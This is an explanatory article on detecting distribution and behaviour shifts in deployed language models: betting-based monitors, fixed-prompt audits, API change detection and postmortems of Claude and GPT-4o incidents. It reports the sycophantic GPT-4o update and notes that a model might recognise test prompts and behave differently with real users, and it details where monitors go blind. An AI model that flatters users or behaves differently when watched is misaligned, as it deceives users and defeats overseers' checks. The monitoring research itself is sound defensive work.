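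Suppose that tax questions at the bank rise from 10% of traffic to 10.5%. The chatbot's failure rate rises from 3.8% to 3.9%, which nobody would stop the service for. Yet a gambler who bets on exactly this change will typically reach a wealth of 20, and raise an alarm, after about 22,000 conversations. A service with a million conversations a day reaches that number in about half an hour. The operator therefore has to decide which changes should raise an alarm.

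### Choosing the null hypothesis

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a strict null hypothesis, exchangeability, on real data. They added a small component to pretrained models that forecast series such as weather, road traffic and electricity use, and it corrected the forecasts as new data came in. A conformal test martingale, the kind of betting monitor that Vovk and colleagues used on wine data, tracked the forecasting errors and raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20. If the errors had been exchangeable, at most about 7 of the 135 runs would have been expected to raise an alarm, but all 135 did. The median first alarm came at step 460, in runs of up to 52,117 steps, and each run raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms.

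The program itself worked properly, since it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable data. A different type of detector did no better on the real data, raising alarms in all 135 runs even with a threshold of 100,000. The alarms were correct in the narrow sense that the forecasting errors were not exchangeable, partly because consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 time steps and so had similar errors. But acting on the alarms did harm on the weather data, where the system's automatic response to repeated alarms made one model's worst error about 12 times larger.

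This was a single forecasting system, not a language model. But conversations also follow daily cycles, and one user often sends several related messages in a row, so there is little reason to expect better results with text. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims a false-alarm guarantee also report how often the monitor goes off on ordinary data.

Operators can also get too many alarms by repeating an ordinary significance test after every observation. In *Who Drifted* (2026), this gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. An e-process avoids this problem, and the added delay in detection can be small. In the benchmark of *What Changed?* (2026), a betting monitor had no false alarms and took 20% longer to detect changes. But an e-process does not prevent unwanted alarms if the null hypothesis is false from the first day.

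The alternative is to include the acceptable changes in the null hypothesis. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) describes such a policy. Before monitoring starts, the operator fixes the largest change it will tolerate and a change it wants to act on. Suppose the bank tolerates tax questions up to 30% of traffic and wants an alarm at 50%. A suitable bet multiplies the wealth by 5/3 after a tax question and by 5/7 after any other. The expected multiplier is exactly 1 at 30% and less than 1 at any lower share, so the false-alarm guarantee covers the whole tolerated range. At 50%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 35 conversations.

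The wealth tends to grow only once the share of tax questions passes about 40%, so a steady 35% exceeds the 30% limit but may never raise an alarm. The limit also has to hold at every step, given everything that came before, so a burst of tax questions on one afternoon can raise an alarm even if the monthly average stays under 30%.

*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) allows a still wider null hypothesis, under which a score may have any distribution whose mean stays below a set limit. If the score marks failures, the method monitors the failure rate, which requires someone to grade live outputs. The theory also assumes that observations before the change are independent and come from one distribution, so it doesn't cover traffic whose mix changes over time, even if the mean stays below the limit.

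### Turning text into numbers

Counting tax questions is easy once someone has decided that they matter. In general, a detector needs a rule for turning text into one or more numbers, and it cannot detect changes that don't affect those numbers.

The simplest way to turn text into a number that can be monitored is to use a classifier score, such as the probability that a prompt is harmful. An embedding keeps more of the text's information, as a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator can then track how far new texts lie from the centre of the old ones. The operator can also train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones and monitor its output. If the classifier does better than chance on texts it has not seen, something has changed. A language model can also propose concepts as yes/no questions,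 such as "Does the customer mention a fee?", and answer them for every text.

Microsoft uses a fixed list of concepts for an assistant in its office software, which has hundreds of millions of users. Privacy rules prevent its developers from reading the conversations, so software inside the protected system assigns each session values on 21 dimensions, such as the user's intent, the tone and the desired output format (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*). It uses a language model to do this, except for dimensions that don't need one, such as the length of the request. The developers then compare live traffic with their test set on each dimension. A score of 1 means the two have identical distributions, and 0 means the test set matches no better than a random reshuffling would.

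The overall score is a weighted average of the scores for each dimension. Experts set the weights, reasoning that a change in what users want matters far more than a change in how formally they write. Dimensions that overlap with others count for less. The developers call an overall score of two thirds or more "good", but they did not derive this cut-off from a false-alarm rate. The average can also hide a complete change in one dimension. For example, with equal weights and no overlap, 20 perfect scores and one zero average 20/21, or about 0.95. Levit and colleagues therefore also report each dimension separately.

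### Sensitivity and breadth

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A monitor that counts mentions of overdraft fees quickly detects a surge in them but misses a surge in questions about cryptocurrency. A monitor that tracks the average distance between embeddings might detect either surge, but it would take longer because each would move the average only slightly.

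Monitoring many concepts at once slows detection, by an amount that is easy to estimate. Suppose the bank runs 100 e-processes and accepts a 5% chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm. Each one is then allowed a 0.05% chance and must reach a wealth of 2,000 to raise an alarm, instead of the 20 that a single e-process would need. Because wealth grows exponentially after a change, reaching 2,000 takes only about 2.5 times as long as reaching 20. That delay is reasonable if the change affects one of the monitored concepts, but the bank won't detect a change that affects none of them.

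A better test cannot remove the problem entirely, because text can change in far more ways than any test can cover well. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) cites a general result that any test of whether data fit a distribution is weak against small departures from it, except possibly in a finite number of directions.

### Learning what to bet on

Zhou and colleagues let the monitor choose its direction as the data arrive. This would normally invalidate the false-alarm guarantee, because anyone who searches a stream for unusual features will find one. Betting avoids the problem because the bettor must choose before seeing each new text. The bettor uses the past stream to choose a witness function, which assigns a number to any text and should give higher numbers after the change than before it. The bettor then stakes a fraction λ of the wealth on the next text.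 The return r is the witness value of that text minus the value expected if nothing has changed. When there is no change, the expected return is therefore zero, whichever function the bettor chose.

Since nobody knows when a change will come, the bettor also stakes one fresh unit at every step, as if the change began there. Adding up all these games gives the update

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λ_t r_t),

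where M is the total wealth and starts at 0. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a relative of Page's CUSUM. If nothing changes and the bets are fair, the expected total is never more than the number of units staked, which is one per text. At an alarm threshold of 1,000, the total at the alarm is at least 1,000, so the average run length must be at least 1,000 texts too.

The expected value without a change is unknown in practice. Zhou and colleagues replace it with the average of the witness function over a calibration set, here a sample of texts from before any change, which need no grades. Three updates with invented numbers and λ = 0.5 show how this works:

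| Text | Witness value | Calibration average | Return | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | (1 + 0) × 1.15 = 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | (1 + 1.15) × 0.90 = 1.94 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | (1 + 1.94) × 1.30 = 3.82 |

The bet on the second text loses, but the total still rises because a fresh unit is added. Before the third text, the bettor switches to a new witness function, which also changes the calibration average. Starting from zero, the total would grow by one per text if every return were zero, reaching 1,000 after 1,000 texts. It would take 80 texts with a steady return of 0.1 and 29 with a steady return of 0.4, so a well-chosen witness function saves a lot of time.

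### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem of Zhou and colleagues is asymptotic. As the calibration set grows without limit, the average run length settles at or above its target, but the theorem doesn't give a sufficient size for the set. It assumes that the texts in the stream are independent and come from one distribution until the change, and that the calibration set is an independent sample from that distribution. The bettor must not use the calibration set to choose the witness function, because a function tuned to score low on those texts would make ordinary new ones look unusual. The witness functions must also stay within fixed limits and come from a class simple enough for the calibration averages to be accurate for all of them at once.

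In simulations, 30 calibration examples were enough for average run lengths up to 10,000. With ten examples, the average fell short at the highest target. But an average over many calibration sets can hide a bad one. If the witness function is a yes/no question to which half of all texts answer yes, about 18% of 30-text calibration samples will contain 12 or fewer yes answers. With 12, the bets stay slightly favourable permanently, and with λ = 0.5 the expected total passes 1,000 after about 80 texts even though nothing has changed. Samples that err in the other direction make false alarms very rare, which pulls the average run length back up. Zhou and colleagues found that alarm times with 30 examples were similar to those with an exact mean, but they used a threshold of 300, and the scores in one of their two simulations varied much less than yes/no answers do.

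Independence is the harder condition to meet, because a user who rewords a refused question violates it. The requirement of a single distribution before the change is the same strict null hypothesis that failed on Han and Qu's forecasts. Learning the direction of a change makes a detector more sensitive but does not determine which changes it should ignore. An operator can influence that only by restricting the witness functions, for example by instructing the language model to propose concepts about the quality of clinical notes, not their style.

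### Restaurant reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues tested their monitors on three kinds of data. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. In streams of bird photographs, either the share showing yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% or the share showing white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The third kind was real clinical notes from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where an AI scribe drafts the notes and clinicians correct them. The vendor updated the scribe's model in February 2026 without disclosing what had changed.

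Monitors that learned their direction outperformed those with a fixed direction on the reviews, the white crowns and the clinical notes, at the same nominal false-alarm level. For yellow bills, a fixed monitor given a description of the true change was about as fast as two of the learning monitors. On the restaurant reviews, the same type of monitor was surprisingly slow, even though its description correctly specified a shift toward ambiance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is hard to write a text whose embedding points in the right direction. The fastest monitor on the restaurant reviews used concepts from a language model, which soon included whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere.

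On the clinical notes, embeddings detected the change better than concepts did, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts. The concepts were more useful for understanding the change. One concept was whether the draft contained unnecessary non-clinical information, and the share of notes that did fell from 93% to 60%. Many rheumatologists agreed that the notes had improved. A bank or hospital that treated every alarm as a threat to safety would have suspended a better product. Not every change was an improvement, though. In some streams, the share of notes with edits that corrected or improved diagnostic information rose from 38% to 59%. The detector can establish that something changed, and the concepts suggest what, but clinicians still have to judge whether patients are better off.

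These tests were easier than a real deployment. Zhou and colleagues built each stream by drawing notes at random from the 60 days before the update and then from the 60 days after it. This removes any gradual drift or weekly cycle within each period and comes close to guaranteeing the independence that the theorem needs. The researchers checked for false alarms on unchanged streams of reviews and photographs but report no such check for the clinical notes. Betting also began only after the first 75 of the 100 notes before the change, so only the remaining 25 could trigger an early false alarm.

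Monitoring with concepts also depends on a second language model, whose answers must stay consistent. If the provider replaces that model without notice, the answers may shift even though the texts have not, and the false-alarm guarantee fails. Cost would also force the operator of a large service to monitor only a sample. A typical stream of clinical notes cost $13.59 to monitor, or more than five cents per note. At that rate, monitoring a million conversations of similar length each day would cost over $50,000 a day.

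### Allowing for input shift

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) changes the null hypothesis so that the monitor can tolerate mild input shift. It starts from the conformal test martingale, which bets on how each new score ranks among the calibration scores. Every calibration example ordinarily counts equally in the ranking, but *WATCH* weights each one by a density ratio, which measures how much more common that kind of input has become.

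When tax questions at the bank rise from 10% to 50% of traffic, each tax question in the calibration set gets a weight of 5 and every other question a weight of 5/9. In a set of 100 questions, the ten tax questions then have the same total weight as the other 90. The weighted failure rate is 11%, the same as the chatbot's new failure rate, so the gambler gains nothing by betting on the extra failures. If the bank also changes its overdraft fee and old answers become wrong, the chatbot fails more often than the weighted rate, and the gambler's wealth grows.

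The widened null hypothesis is that the chance of each outcome for a given input has not changed and that the estimated weights are accurate. The monitor raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that at least one of these is false. As long as both are true, the usual limit on false alarms applies. An alarm could mean a conditional shift, or an input shift so extreme that reweighting cannot correct for it. If customers start writing in a language absent from the calibration set, for instance, there are no examples in that language to give more weight.

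Prinster and colleagues tell the two causes apart by running a second martingale that uses only the distance from each new input to its nearest neighbours in the earlier data. When this input monitor detects a change, the main monitor begins to estimate weights, using a classifier trained to separate old inputs from new ones. If the main monitor raises an alarm after that, the diagnosis is extreme input shift, but if it raises an alarm when the input monitor has not, the diagnosis is conditional shift. This rule is reasonable but can mislead. If the bank changes its fee in the same week that tax questions surge, both monitors may raise alarms and the operator will blame the inputs. An input monitor that is too insensitive would lead the operator to mistake input shift for conditional shift.

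Tolerated shifts can also be harmful. Prinster and colleagues monitor conformal prediction, where reweighting can restore coverage by returning larger answer sets. This doesn't protect a bank that has promised a failure rate of at most 5%. Its chatbot now fails 11% of the time, but an accurately weighted monitor is designed not to raise an alarm for such a shift.

The experiments used neural networks on tables and images. On three tabular datasets, Prinster and colleagues introduced an input shift that did not reduce coverage. The standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms on all three, while WATCH avoided them. On slightly corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard method, and it detected heavy corruption faster, after an average of 130 images compared with 170. After conditional shifts in the tabular data, WATCH raised an alarm within 121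 to 183 observations, compared with 514 to 985 for an earlier method that tracks errors directly. This advantage was much smaller, and almost nil on one dataset, when both methods controlled the average run length rather than the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

All of these experiments provided the correct answer for every example soon after the prediction. Prinster and colleagues leave generative models and agents for future work. For open-ended text, the operator would have to grade live outputs and estimate density ratios between texts. A study of safety classifiers suggests that such estimates can be badly wrong.

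### A benchmark with safety classifiers

A safety classifier estimates the probability that each prompt sent to a language model is harmful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests whether these estimates reveal a change in the prompts. The study covers two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger ones built on language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish or jailbreaks from public collections.

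The detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Leong set each alarm threshold by running the detector on 50 streams without a change. Unlike an e-process, this method gives no guarantee over an unlimited period, but it reflects how the detector behaves on actual scores.

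Leong counted a detection as valid if the alarm came after the change and a matching unchanged stream raised no alarm. By this standard the detector succeeded in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800, so every failure involved a false alarm rather than a missed change. With a window of 100 scores, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts, but it depended heavily on the combination of classifier and change. Detecting the paraphrased requests took an average of 28 prompts with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma.

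As Leong stresses, these figures measure the detection of constructed changes, not of lost accuracy. Most of the new prompts were harmful and all of the old ones were harmless, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would have produced a large change in scores. An alarm may also have little to do with danger. One condition used harmful passages hidden in long, harmless texts, but the test program cut every text after 1,000 characters, so the classifiers saw only harmless material for 200 of the 300 prompts. The detector still raised alarms because the long texts score differently from ordinary prompts.

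The switch also replaced all of the traffic, whereas a real change usually affects only part of it. In a simulation with DeBERTa's scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector reached 80% detection only when at least 20% of prompts were of the new kind. A CUSUM detector reached the same level when 4% were new, though it took about 930 prompts. The CUSUM detector's reliability is uncertain because two runs of Leong's test on mixed traffic gave conflicting results. The detector's false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run and stayed near 6% in the other.

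That test replaced the uniform set of harmless prompts with a mixture that included general conversations, creative writing and code. The false-alarm rate of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, although DeBERTa rated every prompt as safe. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. This remedy works only while the mixture stays the same, so anyone monitoring a general-purpose model still has to decide which changes to allow.

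### When density ratios collapse

Leong also tried to repair conformal prediction sets after an alarm by reweighting the calibration examples, much as WATCH does. Leong estimated the density ratios with a logistic regression trained to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, which have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and limited every weight to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the two groups perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt essentially no chance of having come from the new traffic, so all 300 received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because equal weights are equivalent to no weights, reweighting had almost no effect. When the new prompts were paraphrased requests, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it to only 19%. Only DeBERTa avoided equal weights, and even its weights were of little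 use for one of the three kinds of change.

With several hundred prompts and even more dimensions, a classifier can often find a combination of numbers that separates any two groups, so the perfect separation may not reflect a real difference. Leong split Text-Moderation's harmless prompts at random into groups of 300 and 200. The regression still classified the prompts it had trained on with 94% accuracy, but it did no better than chance on new ones. About 30% of the weights fell to the minimum even though nothing had changed.

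Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions prevented the collapse for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on the public jailbreaks, and their coverage rose to nearly 90%. At 128 dimensions, both collapsed again. The recovery is hard to interpret because every calibration prompt was harmless and every new prompt counted as harmful. Density ratios can correct only for a change in the inputs, but here the right answers had changed too.

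Leong did not run WATCH, but the formula for its ranking suggests a further risk. The new example also has a weight, and it ties with itself in the ranking, so a random number breaks the tie. If old and new texts are perfectly separable and nothing limits the weights, the new example's weight far exceeds all the others combined. Its rank is then almost entirely random, and the main monitor has no evidence of a shift to accumulate. The image experiments of Prinster and colleagues showed no sign of this, since heavier corruption brought faster alarms. With text embeddings, an operator would have to check the weights, because a collapsed ratio can make the main monitor behave as it would under stable traffic.

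## Repeated tests on fixed prompts and changes noticed in real deployments

The detectors described so far compare new traffic with old traffic, and traffic changes whether or not the model does. A tester can avoid this by sending the model the same prompts repeatedly. Because the mix of inputs stays the same, a lasting change in the replies has to come from the model, the software around it or the grader. For a general-purpose model, this is the one setting with a stable reference distribution, and the strict null hypothesis that nothing has changed can be true.

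Suppose the bank keeps a pool of 50,000 customer questions. When its supplier updates the chatbot, the bank draws 3,000 of the questions at random and runs each through the old and new versions. If graders find no question that the old version got right and the new version got wrong, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate on the pool has risen by at most 0.1 percentage points.

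The test does not measure how the chatbot handles questions outside the pool, including those that customers begin to ask next month. It also misses a conditional shift, such as a new overdraft fee, unless someone updates the answer key. The chatbot may also detect that familiar prompts are a test and behave differently with customers.

### Auditing a model for a shift in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, combine fixed prompts with an e-process. Their test compares a baseline model, such as the version that a regulator approved, with the version now in service:

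1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and a behaviour score between 0 and 1. For toxicity, the score can come from Perspective API, a classifier that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic.
2. Both models reply to the same prompt. The baseline's reply gets a score b, and the current model's reply gets a score b′.
3. A small neural network φ converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. The auditor trains it on earlier pairs only, to give higher numbers to the baseline's scores than to the current model's.
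4. The gambler's wealth, which starts at 1, is multiplied by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
5. The auditor raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α. For a false-alarm limit α of 5%, that is 20.

The tolerance applies to the distance between the two models' scores, which is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. The expected multiplier is then at most 1, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α.

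For example, suppose φ is 0.2 for a harmless reply and −0.2 for a toxic one. On 10% of prompts only the new model's reply is toxic, and on 5% only the old model's is. With no tolerance, the wealth grows by 40% on each prompt of the first kind, shrinks by 40% on each prompt of the second kind, and otherwise stays the same. It typically reaches 20 after about 370 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.0038, it takes about 700 prompts.

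As with the bank's limit on tax questions, a change somewhat larger than the tolerance may never raise an alarm. If φ can be at most 0.2, the distance in this example is 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.01, the wealth tends to shrink because the bets gain less than the repeated division by e^0.01 takes away. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects every change beyond the tolerance, but only if the network's bets gain more than the division takes away, which no choice of φ can achieve here.

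The false-alarm limit applies to one continuous test. A regulator who started a new test every week, each with a 5% limit, would have up to a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Carrying the wealth over from week to week keeps the overall limit at 5%, provided the prompts are fresh random draws. The regulator also needs replies from the approved version, and must collect them in advance if the supplier might retire that version.

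### How many prompts the audit needed

In their first experiments, Richter and colleagues set the test to flag any change in a model's behavior. They fine-tuned three open-weight models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, on unsafe replies to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each. They tested every version 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts per test. Even for the Llama versions closest to the original, almost 80% of tests detected a change, and detecting it took fewer prompts for the more heavily altered versions. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, at most one test in 24 gave a false alarm within 4,000 prompts.

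They then trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, such as translation and describing code. This training raised the model's average toxicity, and one version became more toxic than a model trained to refuse less. For a strict audit, they set the tolerance ε at 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At tolerances this low, the test detected all five versions every time, within 4,000 prompts.

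An auditor will struggle to explain what a tolerance of 0.0038 means for readers. The estimated distance depends on how much data the network trains on, and for two of the unsafe Llama versions it was still rising after the researchers had used every prompt in the collection. Perhaps for this reason, one of the five versions exceeded the 5% limit at two settings of ε that should have covered its distance, with three alarms in 24 tests. A bound on the rise in the average toxicity score would be easier to explain, though it would miss changes that leave the average unchanged.

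As with the clinical notes, an alarm can also follow an improvement. In a translation test, the researchers replaced Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, which translates much better, and nearly every run raised an alarm within 100 prompts. Richter and colleagues also acknowledge two limits of the method. It is not designed to find a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, because ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. It also needs a score, and nobody yet knows how to construct a reliable one for behaviours such as deception.

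### Cheap detection of any change at all

A company that rents a model through a programming interface (API) may only need to know whether the supplier is still running the same model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) test for this with prompts chosen because the model's responses to them are unstable, rather than for their content.

Chauvin and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens (words or parts of words), to zero. The model should then always choose the most probable first token. For some prompts, which they call border inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding and small variations between runs decide which one appears. A tiny change to the model's parameters can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

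To find border inputs, the tester sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then sends each border input 50 times to build a reference sample. A routine check sends five border inputs three times each and compares the first tokens with the reference samples. Even if two tokens were still exactly tied, all three draws would agree a quarter of the time, so a missing token on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. In the experiments, the researchers therefore averaged the total variation distance over the prompts.

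The method reached an AUROC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine small open-weight models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The best rival method that also used only the model's output reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. After just one step of fine-tuning on one example, the first method's AUROC was still 0.87.

The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints, each a particular model from a particular supplier, for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint. One of the eight changed because its supplier had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model, as the supplier's public changelog confirmed. The monitored endpoints were mostly inexpensive, and the method had found no border inputs on many other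 candidates.

This is the opposite of an audit with a tolerance. The border inputs have no meaning and no right answer, so an alarm doesn't show whether the change was a safety improvement or a switch to a cheaper, worse model. An alarm can still help in the calibrate-then-monitor argument, because it shows that the bank's failure bound may describe a model no longer in service. The bank would then know to test again, and monitoring this way costs far less than grading conversations every day.

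### Seven changes that reached users

Developers also run fixed tests, and some have described changes that reached users anyway. The main accounts are Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers March and April 2026. The table shows how long each change lasted before the developer began to reverse it.

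| Change | Began | Fix or reversal began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters in replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: compiler fault in choosing words | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| GPT-4o: sycophantic update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
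| Claude Code: loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: limit on length of replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reported. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the harm was concentrated in particular conversations. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted.

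The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or syntax errors into code. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. Anthropic does not report what share of traffic either fault affected.

Benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics all missed the decline that users described. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes and so pass a test despite a fault. With the compiler fault, the same prompt could also work once and fail the next time. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. According to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed reports from users helped the company find the bugs.

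The first fault would have been hard to detect with fixed prompts. Suppose correctly routed requests fail 5% of the time and misrouted ones 15%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 5% to 5.08%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a tester would have to compare about 900,000 graded replies from before the change with as many from after it. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 6.6%, and about 2,600 replies from each period would be enough. The fault would also have been hard to detect with the border-input method, because at 0.8% misrouting about 89% of its 15-query checks would have contained no misrouted request.

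Those estimates also assume that test prompts are routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which doesn't require a general measure of quality and could have caught the second fault much sooner.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update, by contrast, went to everyone who used GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, not to a fraction of requests. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI does not say how many people received the new version, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's total at 500 million users a week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

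The update had passed OpenAI's offline evaluations and done well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared its results with the old version's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were working on related problems.

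After the rollout, OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to fully restore the old version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this failure. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks can favour agreeable replies. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so a model that had learned to please its raters would tend to do well in it. A larger test with the same measure would only have made OpenAI more confident in the result.

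A fixed-prompt audit would probably have detected the change if someone had built a score for sycophancy, because the change was widespread and the old version was available for comparison. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.

### Claude Code in 2026

The three changes of spring 2026 were in Claude Code and related products, and two of them also show how much test results depend on the set-up. A user who repeated fixed prompts through Anthropic's API would have found no change, because the API was unaffected.

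The first change reduced the default amount of reasoning, to shorten long waits. Anthropic says that in its tests, the new setting led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. InfoQ (2026) was therefore not quite right to report that Anthropic's internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three problems. The company considered the loss of intelligence acceptable but its users didn't, and no detector could have settled that disagreement about how much loss to tolerate.

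The second change was meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug discarded it again at every later turn, so Claude no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff did not reveal the bug. A test with fixed prompts would have found it only by leaving a session idle for more than an hour and then continuing for several turns. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company.

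The third change told the model to keep its text short. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the later investigation, one of a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic immediately reversed the change. A comparison on 500 tasks with the same 5% false-alarm limit has only about a 30% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 77%.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It credits users who filed reports or posted reproducible examples with making it possible to find and fix the problems. Some users did their own analysis. According to a widely shared one, described by LeadDev and attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, Claude Code had moved away from a "research-first" way of working. Anthropic gave its full explanation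 about seven weeks after the first change.

### Metrics and complaints

In all three episodes, the developer acted because of user feedback. Users work with the product exactly as the developer ships it, in long sessions and for purposes that no tester chose, and they can notice a problem without needing a score. Their reports can therefore reveal some changes that tests on fixed prompts cannot.

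User complaints are a poor basis for a statistical guarantee. They have no known false-alarm rate, and their number depends on publicity and on how many people use the product. Users may also notice a real decline but misjudge its cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that in 2025 some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately throttling its models, which the company denied. Users also report only what they notice and dislike. A patient may never learn that a drug dose was slightly wrong, and the users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic model.

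Metrics and user complaints work best together. Complaints can show which behaviours to measure, and fixed-prompt tests can then check for them in each later version before release. This would help with sycophancy or stray characters, but not with problems nobody has thought to measure.

These episodes don't show how often metrics fail. Suppose internal tests stop 95 of every 100 harmful changes before release, and users discover the other five. Developers would publish postmortems only about those five, and every postmortem would credit the users. The same postmortems would appear if the tests stopped only five changes, users discovered five and nobody noticed the other 90. To tell these situations apart, developers would have to publish how many changes they tested, how many they stopped and how many problems they found later, or insert known faults and count how many their checks detect.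 Chauvin and colleagues do report a denominator, with eight changes found on 53 endpoints, but this measures how often suppliers change a model rather than how often the change does harm.

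## Changes in behaviour that the inputs do not reveal

Unlike a test on fixed prompts, many monitors of live traffic track only the inputs, which are easy to collect, and not failures, which someone has to find by grading the outputs. An operator who relies on such a monitor assumes that any rise in the failure rate will come with a change in what people ask.

### Two worlds with the same prompts

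Suppose the bank's chatbot fails in 2% of conversations in June, and customers ask the same questions in the same proportions in July. If nothing else changes, the failure rate stays at 2%. Now suppose the bank raises its overdraft fee and several other charges on 1 July. The chatbot keeps quoting the old charges, and its failure rate rises to 10%.

A detector that reads only the prompts cannot tell these worlds apart. The prompts have the same distribution in both worlds, so the probability of an alarm within any number of conversations is also the same. If the operator has limited the chance of a false alarm in the first world to 5%, the chance of a correct alarm in the second is at most 5% too. This limit applies to any detector that reads only the prompts, so more traffic, a better embedding or a more sensitive statistic cannot raise it.

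Reading the replies as well would not help here, because the chatbot writes the same replies in both cases and only the correct answers differ. Reading them does help when the model itself changes, for example after an unannounced update, but someone still has to judge whether the new replies are worse, as with the rheumatology notes.

An operator can calculate a failure rate from inputs only by assuming some link between them. At tax time, the bank could calculate its new failure rate from the new mix of questions if the chatbot still failed on each kind of question as often as before, but the prompts contain no evidence about whether it does.

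### One set of data, two error rates

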